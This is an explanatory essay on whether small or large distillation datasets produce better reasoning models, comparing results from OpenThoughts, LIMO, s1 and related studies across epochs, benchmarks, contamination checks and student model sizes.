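Guha and colleagues changed the training settings as their samples grew. They wanted large batches for speed, but found that large batches on small datasets would leave too few updates. The table below lists the settings, the resulting number of updates, and an estimate of the number of distinct questions in each sample, assuming the team drew examples at random. A sample that contains a share s of the dataset misses all 16 answers to a given question with probability (1 − s)¹⁶, so the expected number of distinct questions is 75,000 × (1 − (1 − s)¹⁶).

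| Examples | Questions (estimated) | Answers per question | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1.0 | 7 | 96 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 1.1 | 5 | 128 | 390 |
| 30,000 | 25,000 | 1.2 | 5 | 128 | 1,170 |
| 100,000 | 56,000 | 1.8 | 5 | 512 | 980 |
| 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 13.3 | 5 | 512 | 9,800 |
| 1,200,000 | 75,000 | 16.0 | 5 | 512 | 11,700 |

The last three update counts are upper limits because, for datasets above 31,600 examples, the team packed short traces into longer training sequences, which reduces the number of updates.

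The largest dataset in the table has 1,200 times as many examples as the smallest, and training on it takes about 160 times as many updates. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more data and more training. Guha and colleagues also doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, each time they changed the settings.

The run with 100,000 examples made fewer updates than the run with 30,000. That may be part of the reason the LiveCodeBench score dipped at 100,000 examples, though the higher learning rate could also have caused it.

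The next step, to a million examples, raised the same score by 12 points. By the estimate above, it added only a third more questions, while answers per question rose from about 2 to 13 and updates rose tenfold. Unless the new questions were unusually valuable, most of the gain must have come from more answers per question, more updates or both.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on a thousand examples with 315 updates, while the OpenThoughts run of that size used 73. The OpenThoughts student may have been undertrained, which would make the left end of the curve too low and its rise too steep. But the number of updates is an imperfect measure of training, since each update averages over a whole batch. Counting repeats, the OpenThoughts student was trained on 7,000 examples and s1 on 5,000. Guha and colleagues had also searched for suitable settings at each scale, rather than applying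 a recipe for large datasets to small ones.

### Many passes through a small dataset

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares datasets of different sizes while holding the number of training updates fixed. The researchers fine-tuned three pre-trained models on 200 to 51,200 examples from the data used to train Olmo 3, an open model. The examples covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation, and each smaller set was part of the next larger one. With a batch size of one, each example requires one update per epoch, so 51,200 updates allowed one epoch on 51,200 examples, 16 epochs on 3,200, or 128 epochs on 400.

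The scores below are averages over AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem and four to each GPQA question.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
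| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

All three models scored lowest when trained on the largest dataset. Olmo3-7B scored 21 points higher after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. The learning rate doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers chose it to suit the single pass through the 51,200 examples.

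The two Qwen models weaken the result's apparently strong support for the less-is-more claim. On a fixed budget, Qwen3-8B did best with 3,200 different examples and Qwen3-4B with 6,400, and both scored well below their best with 400.

The researchers propose deciding when to stop repeating the data by tracking token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that match the model's top prediction. For Olmo3-7B, it rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, and the benchmark scores leveled off at about the same point. The signal came slightly late for Qwen3-4B, whose score peaked at 96.1% token accuracy and had fallen by more than 3 points by the time token accuracy reached 99.9%.

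Olmo3-7B's benchmark scores improved as the number of epochs rose, even though it memorized its training answers and got worse at predicting traces it had never seen, which are usual signs of overfitting. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell less after repeated training on 200 examples than after a single pass through a larger set with the same number of updates.

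### Learning to finish an answer

Part of what the model learned from repetition was to finish its answers within the token limit. Across the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and hit the 30,000-token limit on the rest. After 32 epochs, it finished 89%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so a model that reasons well can still score badly if it often hits the limit.

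A breakdown of Olmo3-7B's GPQA answers, all from runs with 51,200 updates, shows how much this matters:

| Epochs | Examples | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The overall score tripled while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed, so most of the advantage of repetition on this test seems to come from finishing more answers. The comparison may be unfair to the model with 16 epochs, since a model that finishes only a third of its answers may be finishing those to the easier questions. The overall scores here are also a few points higher than in the paper's main results, which give 34.0 for 16 epochs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

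The researchers describe memorization and finishing as accompanying the improvement. They don't claim to have found its cause, and write that the mechanism "remains poorly understood".

### When new examples are worth more than repetition

A second experiment in the same study allows a direct comparison between more passes and more examples. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 updates. Compared with any run on the smaller budget, a run on the larger one can either train for four times as many epochs on the same examples or use four times as many examples for the same number of epochs.

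| Starting run | Score | Four times the epochs | Four times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 10.6 | 24.1 | 13.3 |
| 3,200 examples, 2 epochs | 17.3 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 epochs | 22.1 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| 800 examples, 8 epochs | 25.4 | 30.1 | 33.3 |

When a model had seen its examples only one, two or four times, more repetition added 13 to 16 points, while new examples added 1 to 3. After eight epochs, new examples helped more. Repeating the 800 examples added 4.7 points, while moving to 3,200 examples added 7.9. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the score from 26.1 to 35.5.

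The exact position of the reversal is uncertain because the evidence for it is a single pair of runs, and the researchers used one random seed. The reversal also depends on the teacher, since new examples from a weak one apparently added little. When the solutions came from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, quadrupling the examples at eight or 16 epochs left the score about the same, while more repetition of the 800 examples still raised it from 11.4 to 20.2.

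This is good evidence that models are often undertrained on small datasets. With 1,600 examples, the student gained 13 points from extra passes alone, and a run stopped at four epochs would have understated how much those examples could help. If the small runs on a scaling curve stop too early, part of the apparent benefit of more data comes from more training.

The study doesn't rule out that a large dataset is better than a small one when the model trains on both for long enough. The largest set, with 51,200 examples, got only one epoch, and the results for smaller sets suggest that this is far too little. Sixteen epochs would have taken 819,200 updates, 16 times the maximum budget.

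The large datasets discussed earlier didn't have that handicap. DeepSeek trained its students for two to three epochs, and every run on the OpenThoughts curve lasted at least five. In the full OpenThoughts3 run, each question appeared up to 80 times, with 16 different answers repeated five times each. The repetition results are therefore a reason to doubt the score at a thousand examples, but they don't explain the rise from 100,000 to a million, where the number of epochs stayed the same. To test whether new examples caused that rise, someone would have to keep training on the 100,000 examples until the score stopped improving.

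### New questions or new answers

Guha and colleagues compared new questions with new answers while keeping the number of examples at 31,600. In one version, each example had its own question. In the others, each question appeared with four or 16 different answers from the teacher. The number of examples was the same each time, so a difference in the amount of training is unlikely to explain the results. The table gives average scores on the eight tests used to choose the recipe, for datasets in each of three subjects:

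| Answers per question | Questions (at most) | Mathematics data | Programming data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 1,975 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 36.2 |

Using fewer than 2,000 questions instead of 31,600 lowered the average score by 1.6 points in mathematics and raised it by 1.5 in programming and 1.2 in science. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.6, so the drop in mathematics is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but all three differences are small given that the number of questions was cut sixteenfold.

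The paper's text ranks four answers per question first in mathematics and 16 second, but its detailed scores put one answer first of these three, 16 second and four last. The team chose 16 because it made the dataset easier to enlarge. That is sensible when good questions are scarce, but the scores are little evidence that extra answers are better than extra questions in mathematics.

The comparison also can't show whether extra answers can still substitute for new questions in larger datasets. Sixteen answers to each of 2,000 questions may be about as useful as one answer to each of 32,000, but 16 answers to each of 75,000 questions might still be less useful than one answer to each of 1.2 million.

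### Five hundred questions against sixteen thousand

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* describes a wider test of the same trade-off. The researchers drew between 500 and 16,000 problems from a collection of competition mathematics and had Qwen3-4B write between 128 and four solutions to each, for about 64,000 in all. They then discarded the incorrect ones, which left datasets of roughly equal size, and trained four students on each. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, with 16 answers to each problem:

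| Student | Before training | 500 problems × 128 | 4,000 problems × 16 | 16,000 problems × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 38.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 28.8 |

Every student improved by more than 11 points, and the number of different problems made almost no difference. In a related experiment, the researchers trained two larger students only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B, with many solutions to each problem. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems, which is also evidence about whether the students already had the ability.

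The correctness of the solutions also mattered little. Models trained only on solutions with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate in mathematics as models trained on correct ones. The researchers conclude that distillation mainly teaches models how to work through problems, for example by breaking them into steps, and that the facts in the traces matter less. They note that many of the wrong solutions were nearly right, with a sound approach but an arithmetic error.

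New questions brought the largest gains in OpenCodeReasoning, but they were also harder and more varied than the old ones. In the mathematics experiment, the 500 problems were a random sample from the same collection as the 16,000, so the larger set contained more problems of the same kind. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since a model could benefit from new kinds of question but not from more of a kind it has already practised.

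The experiment kept the number of solutions roughly constant, but another in the study increased it. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 512 correct solutions, then added five incorrect solutions for each correct one, and the average score rose from 20.4 to 26.4. They trained for 15 epochs each time, so with their usual batch size of 128, the number of updates also rose, from 60 to 360. The extra solutions may have helped, but 60 updates is so few that longer training on the original 512 might have brought some of the same gain.

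### Longer traces

Most of the solutions in that study were short because Qwen3-4B wrote them with long reasoning switched off. They averaged 1,337 tokens, about a ninth of the average in the OpenThoughts3 sample. The researchers also made a dataset with long reasoning switched on, where solutions averaged 9,062 tokens. They collected half as many attempts per problem for it, so it had at most 24,000 examples, compared with 22,222 in the dataset of short solutions.

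With the standard training method, all four students scored higher on the five mathematics tests after training on the long traces:

| Student | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 30.3 |

The number of examples grew by at most 8%, so it explains little of the gain. The long traces contained several times as many tokens, but they also differed in content, with more checking and more changes of approach.

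Guha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed long traces from their sample of 12,000. The student's average on four tests fell from 51.4 to 42.3 when they cut traces longer than 8,192 tokens, and to 34.2 when they cut those longer than 2,048. Because the filter removed whole examples, it left fewer examples as well as shorter ones. It probably also removed the hardest questions, which tend to need the longest answers.

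## Does the answer depend on the benchmark?

The answer depends largely on the benchmark. Models that seem to stop improving on one test can improve by 15 or 20 points on another, so part of the plateau comes from tests that leave no room for improvement. Other scores stay flat because the training data doesn't cover what the test measures, or because the teacher model also does badly on it. AIME24 is also so small that chance can hide or create a difference of several points.

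### The same models on an easy test and a hard one

On MATH500 alone, the three OpenThoughts3 runs that gave the AIME24 slope would suggest a plateau at 100,000 examples. Guha and colleagues' 7B student scored 84.0 on MATH500 with 12,000 examples, 89.0 with 100,000 and 90.0 with 1.2 million. The final twelvefold increase in data added 14.7 points on AIME24 but only 1 point on MATH500, which is five problems and within the margin of error.

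A high score has less room to rise, so comparing the share of errors removed by each increase in data is fairer. Going from 12,000 to 100,000 examples removed 31% of the student's errors on both tests. The next increase removed 32% of the remaining errors on AIME24 but only 9% on MATH500, so the last errors on MATH500 seem unusually hard to remove.

One reason is that the student had nearly caught up with its teacher, QwQ-32B. Another may be grading errors. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's distilled 7B model at 88.0 on MATH500, whereas Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured it at 94.1 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. If the software Guha and colleagues used marked some correct answers wrong, even a perfect model would have scored well below 100.

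In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left MATH500 out of their experiments because reasoning models had saturated it. They collected published scores for five 32B models trained on between 800 and 800,000 examples. The scores range from 86.6 for LIMO to 93.0 for s1 and don't follow dataset size; the model trained on 800,000 examples scored 89.4. LIMO's developers reported a score 8 points higher than the one in this collection, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst of the five models.

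### Tests that stay flat with room to spare

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects. Guha and colleagues used 512 of its multiple-choice questions and found that scores didn't improve with more data. The student model scored 12.7 before fine-tuning and 10.2 after fine-tuning on 1.2 million examples.

This flat line is weak evidence about the value of the data, because QwQ-32B scored only 10.3, and a student has little to gain from imitating a teacher that does worse than it does. None of the nine models that Guha and colleagues tested through commercial services scored above 22.7. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* makes a similar point about extra computing at answer time, which produces a flat scaling curve if the tasks are too easy or so hard that models rarely reach a correct solution.

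At 32B, fine-tuning changed scores on the same exam's mathematics questions slightly. Sun and colleagues report that the starting model answered 5.6% of the open-answer questions correctly, compared with 5.2% for s1.1, 7.6% for LIMO and 9.6% for OpenThinker, which was trained on 114,000 examples. On the multiple-choice questions, s1.1 did best.

The GPQA Diamond results are harder to attribute to the benchmark. The five 32B models that Sun and colleagues compared scored between 57.6 and 61.6 on it, again not in order of dataset size. Saturation can't explain this, since R1 scores above 70. The likelier explanation is that these datasets are mostly mathematics, so much of the extra data would be irrelevant to a science test. When Meta's researchers drew questions from many subjects in NaturalThoughts, GPQA Diamond scores kept rising as they added data.

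### How far chance can move an AIME score

If a model solves half of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points. This is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true average on problems of the same kind. The error has two sources. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and the 30 problems may happen to suit it or not. Repeated runs reduce only the first.

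Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves problem i, n the number of problems and K the number of runs. Then

error² = (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (nK) + (variance of pᵢ) / n.

Results that Sun and colleagues published for the 32B version of s1.1 allow a rough estimate of both terms. Over eight attempts at each AIME24 problem, s1.1 always solved four of the problems and never solved another four. It averaged 91.3% on a group of ten and 31.3% on the remaining twelve. Treating the problems in each group as equally hard gives these errors, in points:

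| Runs | From sampling answers | From the choice of problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Running the test ten times removes most of the random variation in a model's answers, but the combined error only falls from 9 points to 7. Running it 64 times, as DeepSeek did, barely lowers the error further, so a larger reduction would require more problems.

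Testing two models on the same problems cancels part of the error that comes from the choice of problems, because an easy or hard set affects both scores. With ten runs per model, random variation in the answers adds an error of about 3 points to the difference between the scores. The 14.7-point rise on AIME24 is far too large to be explained by this variation. It is less certain how large the rise would be on 30 other problems, so results from other contests matter. s1's comparison of 1,000 and 59,000 examples is much weaker evidence, because its 95% interval is 33 points wide.

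### The effect of test settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choice of tokens. Each model's scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations, but with 30 independent answers a standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

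Other settings mattered as well:

- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak scores but less stable ones.
- Changing top-p, which controls how many unlikely tokens the model may choose from, moved them by up to 8.
- Running DeepSeek's 7B model on five different computing clusters moved its AIME24 score by up to 6.
- Switching from one testing program to another lowered the 7B version of s1.1 from 22.2 to 17.7 on AIME24, while DeepSeek's 1.5B model scored 26.6 with both.

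Cutting answers short or leaving out the prompt format a model was trained with also lowered scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME, but published scores often come from fewer. The group reports that LIMO's developers used a single run at temperature 0 and OpenThinker's used five runs at 0.7. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues that researchers should treat a score as a property of the whole system, including the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling method and the stopping rule.

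### Small and large datasets under the same conditions

These problems make retests under the same conditions more useful than published scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC23 and three for the other tests. Minerva and OlympiadBench are also collections of hard problems.

| Model | Examples | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
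|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 59.5 | 80.8 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 60.2 | 84.7 | 39.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 37.9 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1,000,000 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 46.9 |

The recipes differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but it does show that the choice of benchmark could easily change the conclusion. From 1,000 to 17,000 examples, the AIME scores barely move, while MATH500 and OlympiadBench each rise by almost 4 points. From 114,000 to a million, the AIME and AMC23 scores rise by 15 to 22 points, while the other three fall by 4 to 9.

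Hochlehnert and colleagues see the falls as evidence that OpenThinker2's developers had fitted their data too closely to the tests they reported. That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain the gain on AIME25. DeepSeek's 7B model matched OpenThinker2 on both AIME contests but scored 94.1 on MATH500, so a model this good at AIME would normally do much better than OpenThinker2's 81.6. Errors in extracting or grading its answers could also explain the low score. LIMO's test of OpenThoughts-114K found the same odd combination of a good AIME24 score and a poor MATH500 score.

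Sun and colleagues retested the 32B models on AIME24, with eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1. They also divided the problems into four tiers:

- The 4 easy problems are those the starting model solved more than half the time.
- The 10 medium problems are those that models trained on about a thousand examples solved more than half the time.
- The 4 extremely hard problems defeated nearly every model, with success rates below 10%.
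- The 12 hard problems are the rest.

| Model | Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 96.9 | 58.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
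| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 800,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 | – | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

OpenThinker beat LIMO by 10 points here, whereas LIMO's developers found their model 13 points ahead of one trained on OpenThinker's 114,000 examples. They tested the revised LIMO against their own copy of OpenThinker, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. But LIMO's lead, the main support for the harm claim, doesn't hold up when the models are compared under the same conditions.

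Nearly all the difference between the small and large datasets comes from the 12 hard problems. s1.1 trails OpenThinker2 by only 6 points on the medium tier but by 33 on the hard tier. The way the problems were sorted exaggerates this contrast, because Sun and colleagues defined the medium tier using LIMO's and s1.1's scores. Difficulty ratings from a separate model would avoid this circularity. For example, Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate mathematics questions from 1 to 10, and R1 solved over 75% of those at the lowest level and under 57% at the highest.

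### How many examples each tier needed

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because they trained new models that had not been used in the sorting. They took problems from OpenR1-Math, a large open collection with traces from R1, dropped traces with wrong answers, and drew sets of different sizes from a mix of mathematical subjects. They trained the same 32B model on each set for five epochs.

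| Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred examples made the model worse. With batches of 32, that run made only about 16 weight updates, perhaps too few to teach the model to complete a long trace. Here too, larger datasets meant more updates.

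Scores on the medium tier were close to their maximum by 1,000 examples. The subject of the examples mattered little, as models trained on a thousand traces from algebra, geometry or five other areas all scored between 87% and 93% on this tier. Trace length and the choice of teacher model mattered more. With short traces, or with Gemini's traces instead of R1's, the model scored below 90%.

A thousand examples were clearly not enough for the hard tier. Its score rose from 28.4 to 52.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, when the medium tier had only about 4 points left to gain. Averaging the tiers hides this difference, because the overall score rose by 11 points, less than half the gain on the hard tier.

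Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the hard tier grows logarithmically and levels off at about 65%. But that is OpenThinker2's score, the last and highest on their curve, and there are no later points to show whether accuracy levels off there. There is better evidence for a lower plateau, since the scores with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 114,000 and 800,000 examples all lie between 47.9 and 52.1. Only OpenThinker2 scored higher, by 12 to 17 points.

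The long flat stretch is the strongest evidence that scores on hard problems plateau, although it starts at 5,000 examples rather than 1,000. However, each score is based on 96 answers to 12 problems, so random variation in the answers alone can move it by about 5 points. The two largest datasets in the stretch also came from other developers, who used different recipes. OpenThinker2's gain may likewise come from its new question sources.

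The same study found only a small benefit from choosing questions carefully. For each hard AIME24 problem, Sun and colleagues picked the 90 most similar questions in the collection, which gave about a thousand examples. Training on these gave a hard-tier score of 33.6, compared with 28.4 for a random thousand. Doubling the random set raised the score to 38.5, even though the selected set had the unfair advantage of being chosen to resemble the test. Training on a thousand questions unlike those in AIME24 lowered the score to 20.3, a larger change than the gain from similar questions.

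No amount of fine-tuning data helped with the four extremely hard problems. R1 solved them only 9.4% of the time, so models could learn little from its traces. STILL-3, a model that runs Python code as it reasons, reached 25%. One of the four problems asks for the chance that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. R1 could count the arrangements with four blue corners when asked about them separately. When given the full problem, it kept choosing a method that needed far more calculation and got the count wrong.

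### Why hard problems keep improving

Compounding errors can make one dataset look sufficient on easy problems and insufficient on hard ones. If a model must get every step of a solution right, its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances at each step.

Sun and colleagues checked this on a geometry problem that they broke into four parts:

| Model | Lowest score on a part | Product of the four scores | Score on the whole problem |
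|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 25.0 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| s1.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 |

With only eight attempts at each, the match is close enough to be plausible. If a hypothetical model's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises from 81% to 90% on a two-step problem and from 35% to 60% on a ten-step problem, so the same improvement looks almost three times as large on the harder problem.

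The results from repeated attempts also fit this. Four copies of a model trained on a thousand geometry traces had eight attempts each at AIME24, and together they solved 90% of the problems at least once. R1 solved the same share in eight attempts, but its average score was much higher, at 78.8 compared with 58.6 for the smaller model. The smaller model had the advantage of 32 attempts in all, but the result suggests that unreliability held it back more than the lack of a workable method did.

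Scores on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems rose steadily in the OpenThoughts runs, which supports the same conclusion. This surprised Guha and colleagues, who had expected scores on the hard problems to stay very low.

### Did test problems leak into the training data?

Contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, could distort the comparison in two ways. A larger fine-tuning set is more likely to include a test problem, which would exaggerate the benefit of more data. The pre-training data may also include test problems, in which case even a small fine-tuning set might bring out memorized answers, making its gain look too large.

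Guha and colleagues guarded against the first risk with two filters. They dropped any training question that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question, or that was at least 75% similar to one, based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. They tried the filters on 3,092 test questions, some reworded or reformatted, and 3,000 clean questions. The filters missed 12 of the first group and wrongly removed 1.4% of the second, and a thoroughly paraphrased test question could still get through.

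No one who fine-tunes a model can filter its pre-training data. The problems in MATH500 have been public since 2021, and those in AIME24 appeared in early 2024, before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Later contests are a better safeguard. AIME25 and a harder student contest, HMMT, took place in February 2025, after that release. Guha and colleagues set both aside while designing their recipe, along with the later LiveCodeBench problems:

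| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench 2023–24 | LiveCodeBench 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 7B model | 15.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 36.2 | 16.3 |
| After OpenThoughts3 | 69.0 | 53.3 | 42.7 | 64.5 | 51.7 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 78.3 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 88.6 | 67.2 |

The student scored lower on the newer tests, but so did its teacher, which suggests that the tests are harder. Fine-tuning closed 85% of the gap between student and teacher on AIME24, 83% on AIME25 and 89% on HMMT. In programming, it closed more of the gap on the newer problems than on the older ones. If leaked problems had produced much of the gain, fine-tuning should have closed less of the gap on the later contests.

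MATH500 has no later edition, so this kind of comparison is impossible. Of the tests, it has the least room for improvement and is the most exposed to leaks.

### Outside the usual tests

The tests in the small-set papers could also be too narrow. Guha and colleagues tested models on the Alice in Wonderland problems, simple word problems that come in several versions with different details but the same solution. They sampled 100 answers to each version. OpenThinker-32B was almost always right on two versions and almost always wrong on another. s1.1 and LIMO were similarly erratic, so training OpenThinker-32B on more than a hundred times as much data hadn't fixed the problem.

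The later and larger OpenThoughts releases made the model worse on HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with requests for help with harmful acts such as cybercrime. The starting 7B model gave a fully harmful answer to 14.5% of the 400 prompts, compared with 36.8% for OpenThinker, 42.8% for OpenThinker2 and 55.5% for OpenThinker3. None of this training data was meant to keep the model safe. The recipes changed between releases, and Guha and colleagues didn't run HarmBench on s1.1 or LIMO, so it is unclear whether training on a thousand examples would have done less damage.

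### Which small-set results hold on the 2025 contest

AIME25 is the best check on the original claims because it is newer and somewhat harder than AIME24. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the 7B version of s1.1 gained 6.7 points over its starting model on AIME24 and 13.7 on AIME25, so its improvement can't depend on remembered AIME24 answers. OpenThinker2 gained 40.7 points on AIME24 and 33.7 on AIME25. A thousand examples therefore produced about a sixth of OpenThinker2's gain on AIME24 and about two fifths of its gain on AIME25.

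Sun and colleagues repeated their 32B experiments on AIME25 and found the same pattern. A thousand R1 traces from almost any area of mathematics were enough for near-perfect scores on the medium problems. Accuracy on the hard problems kept rising with the logarithm of dataset size, up to the million examples used to train OpenThinker2. Models trained on a thousand unselected traces also did about as well as s1.1 and LIMO.

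A small set of examples therefore still produces large gains on the newer contest, at least with R1 as the teacher. The careful selection used for s1.1 and LIMO had no special value there, since random traces from the same teacher worked about as well. Adding more examples brings no further gain on problems of medium difficulty, which a model can master with about a thousand examples, but it does help on harder ones.

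## Does the answer depend on the model being trained?

A thousand examples improve a large model far more than a small one. The best-known results with small datasets come from a 32B model, while the OpenThoughts curves come from a 7B model, so part of the dispute comes from comparing different models. Model size therefore helps explain why the first gain is so large in some experiments, but larger models also keep improving after the first thousand examples.

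### LIMO's tests of pre-training and size

Ye and colleagues expected that the more a model had learned about a subject in pre-training, the fewer fine-tuning examples it would need. They say recent models have learned far more mathematics than earlier ones. By their count, Llama 2's training data came to 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3's included 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

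"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" tested whether the result depends on the model by fine-tuning both Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 examples. The two models have the same architecture, but Alibaba pre-trained the older one on poorer data, especially in mathematics and programming.

| Student | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, after LIMO | 9.2 | 65.2 |
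| Qwen2.5, before LIMO | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5, after LIMO | 63.3 | 95.6 |

The older model scored lower after fine-tuning than the newer one had before it. LIMO's first version, which had 817 examples, produced a similar gap on AIME24, where the older model scored 10.0 and the newer one scored 57.1. This is strong evidence that 800 good examples aren't enough for some 32B models. It is weaker evidence that pre-training explains the gap, because Alibaba had also post-trained the two models differently.

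Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 800 examples. The 3B model scored 2.5 on AIME24, or three correct answers in 120 attempts, while the 32B model scored 63.3 and the 72B model 68.3. On MATH500, the 72B model scored 94.8, slightly below the 32B model's 95.6.

Both experiments kept the dataset at about 800 examples. They show that weaker students end up with lower scores, which would probably be true with any dataset. The hypothesis more specifically predicts that a weaker student needs more examples to get the same benefit. Testing that requires at least two students and two dataset sizes.

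### The same datasets with a 7B and a 32B student

The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues allow a rough version of this test, because the first tested 7B models, the second tested 32B models, and three of the datasets appear in both. The table shows each model's gain on AIME24 over its starting score.

| Dataset | Examples | Gain, 7B | Gain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 41.7 |
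| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | 18.2 | 49.6 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 1,000,000 | 40.7 | 57.1 |

The 7B and 32B students started within about 2 points of each other, but the thousand examples in s1.1 raised the 32B student's score six times as much as the 7B student's. The 32B student gained 73% as much from s1.1 as from the million-example dataset, while the 7B student gained only 16% as much. The 7B figure may be too low, since on AIME25 it was about two fifths. The recipes also differed between datasets, but they did so for both students, so they don't easily explain the difference between the students.

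This explains much of the disagreement between the two sides, because someone training the 32B student would see most of the improvement within the first thousand examples, while someone training the 7B student would see most of it later.

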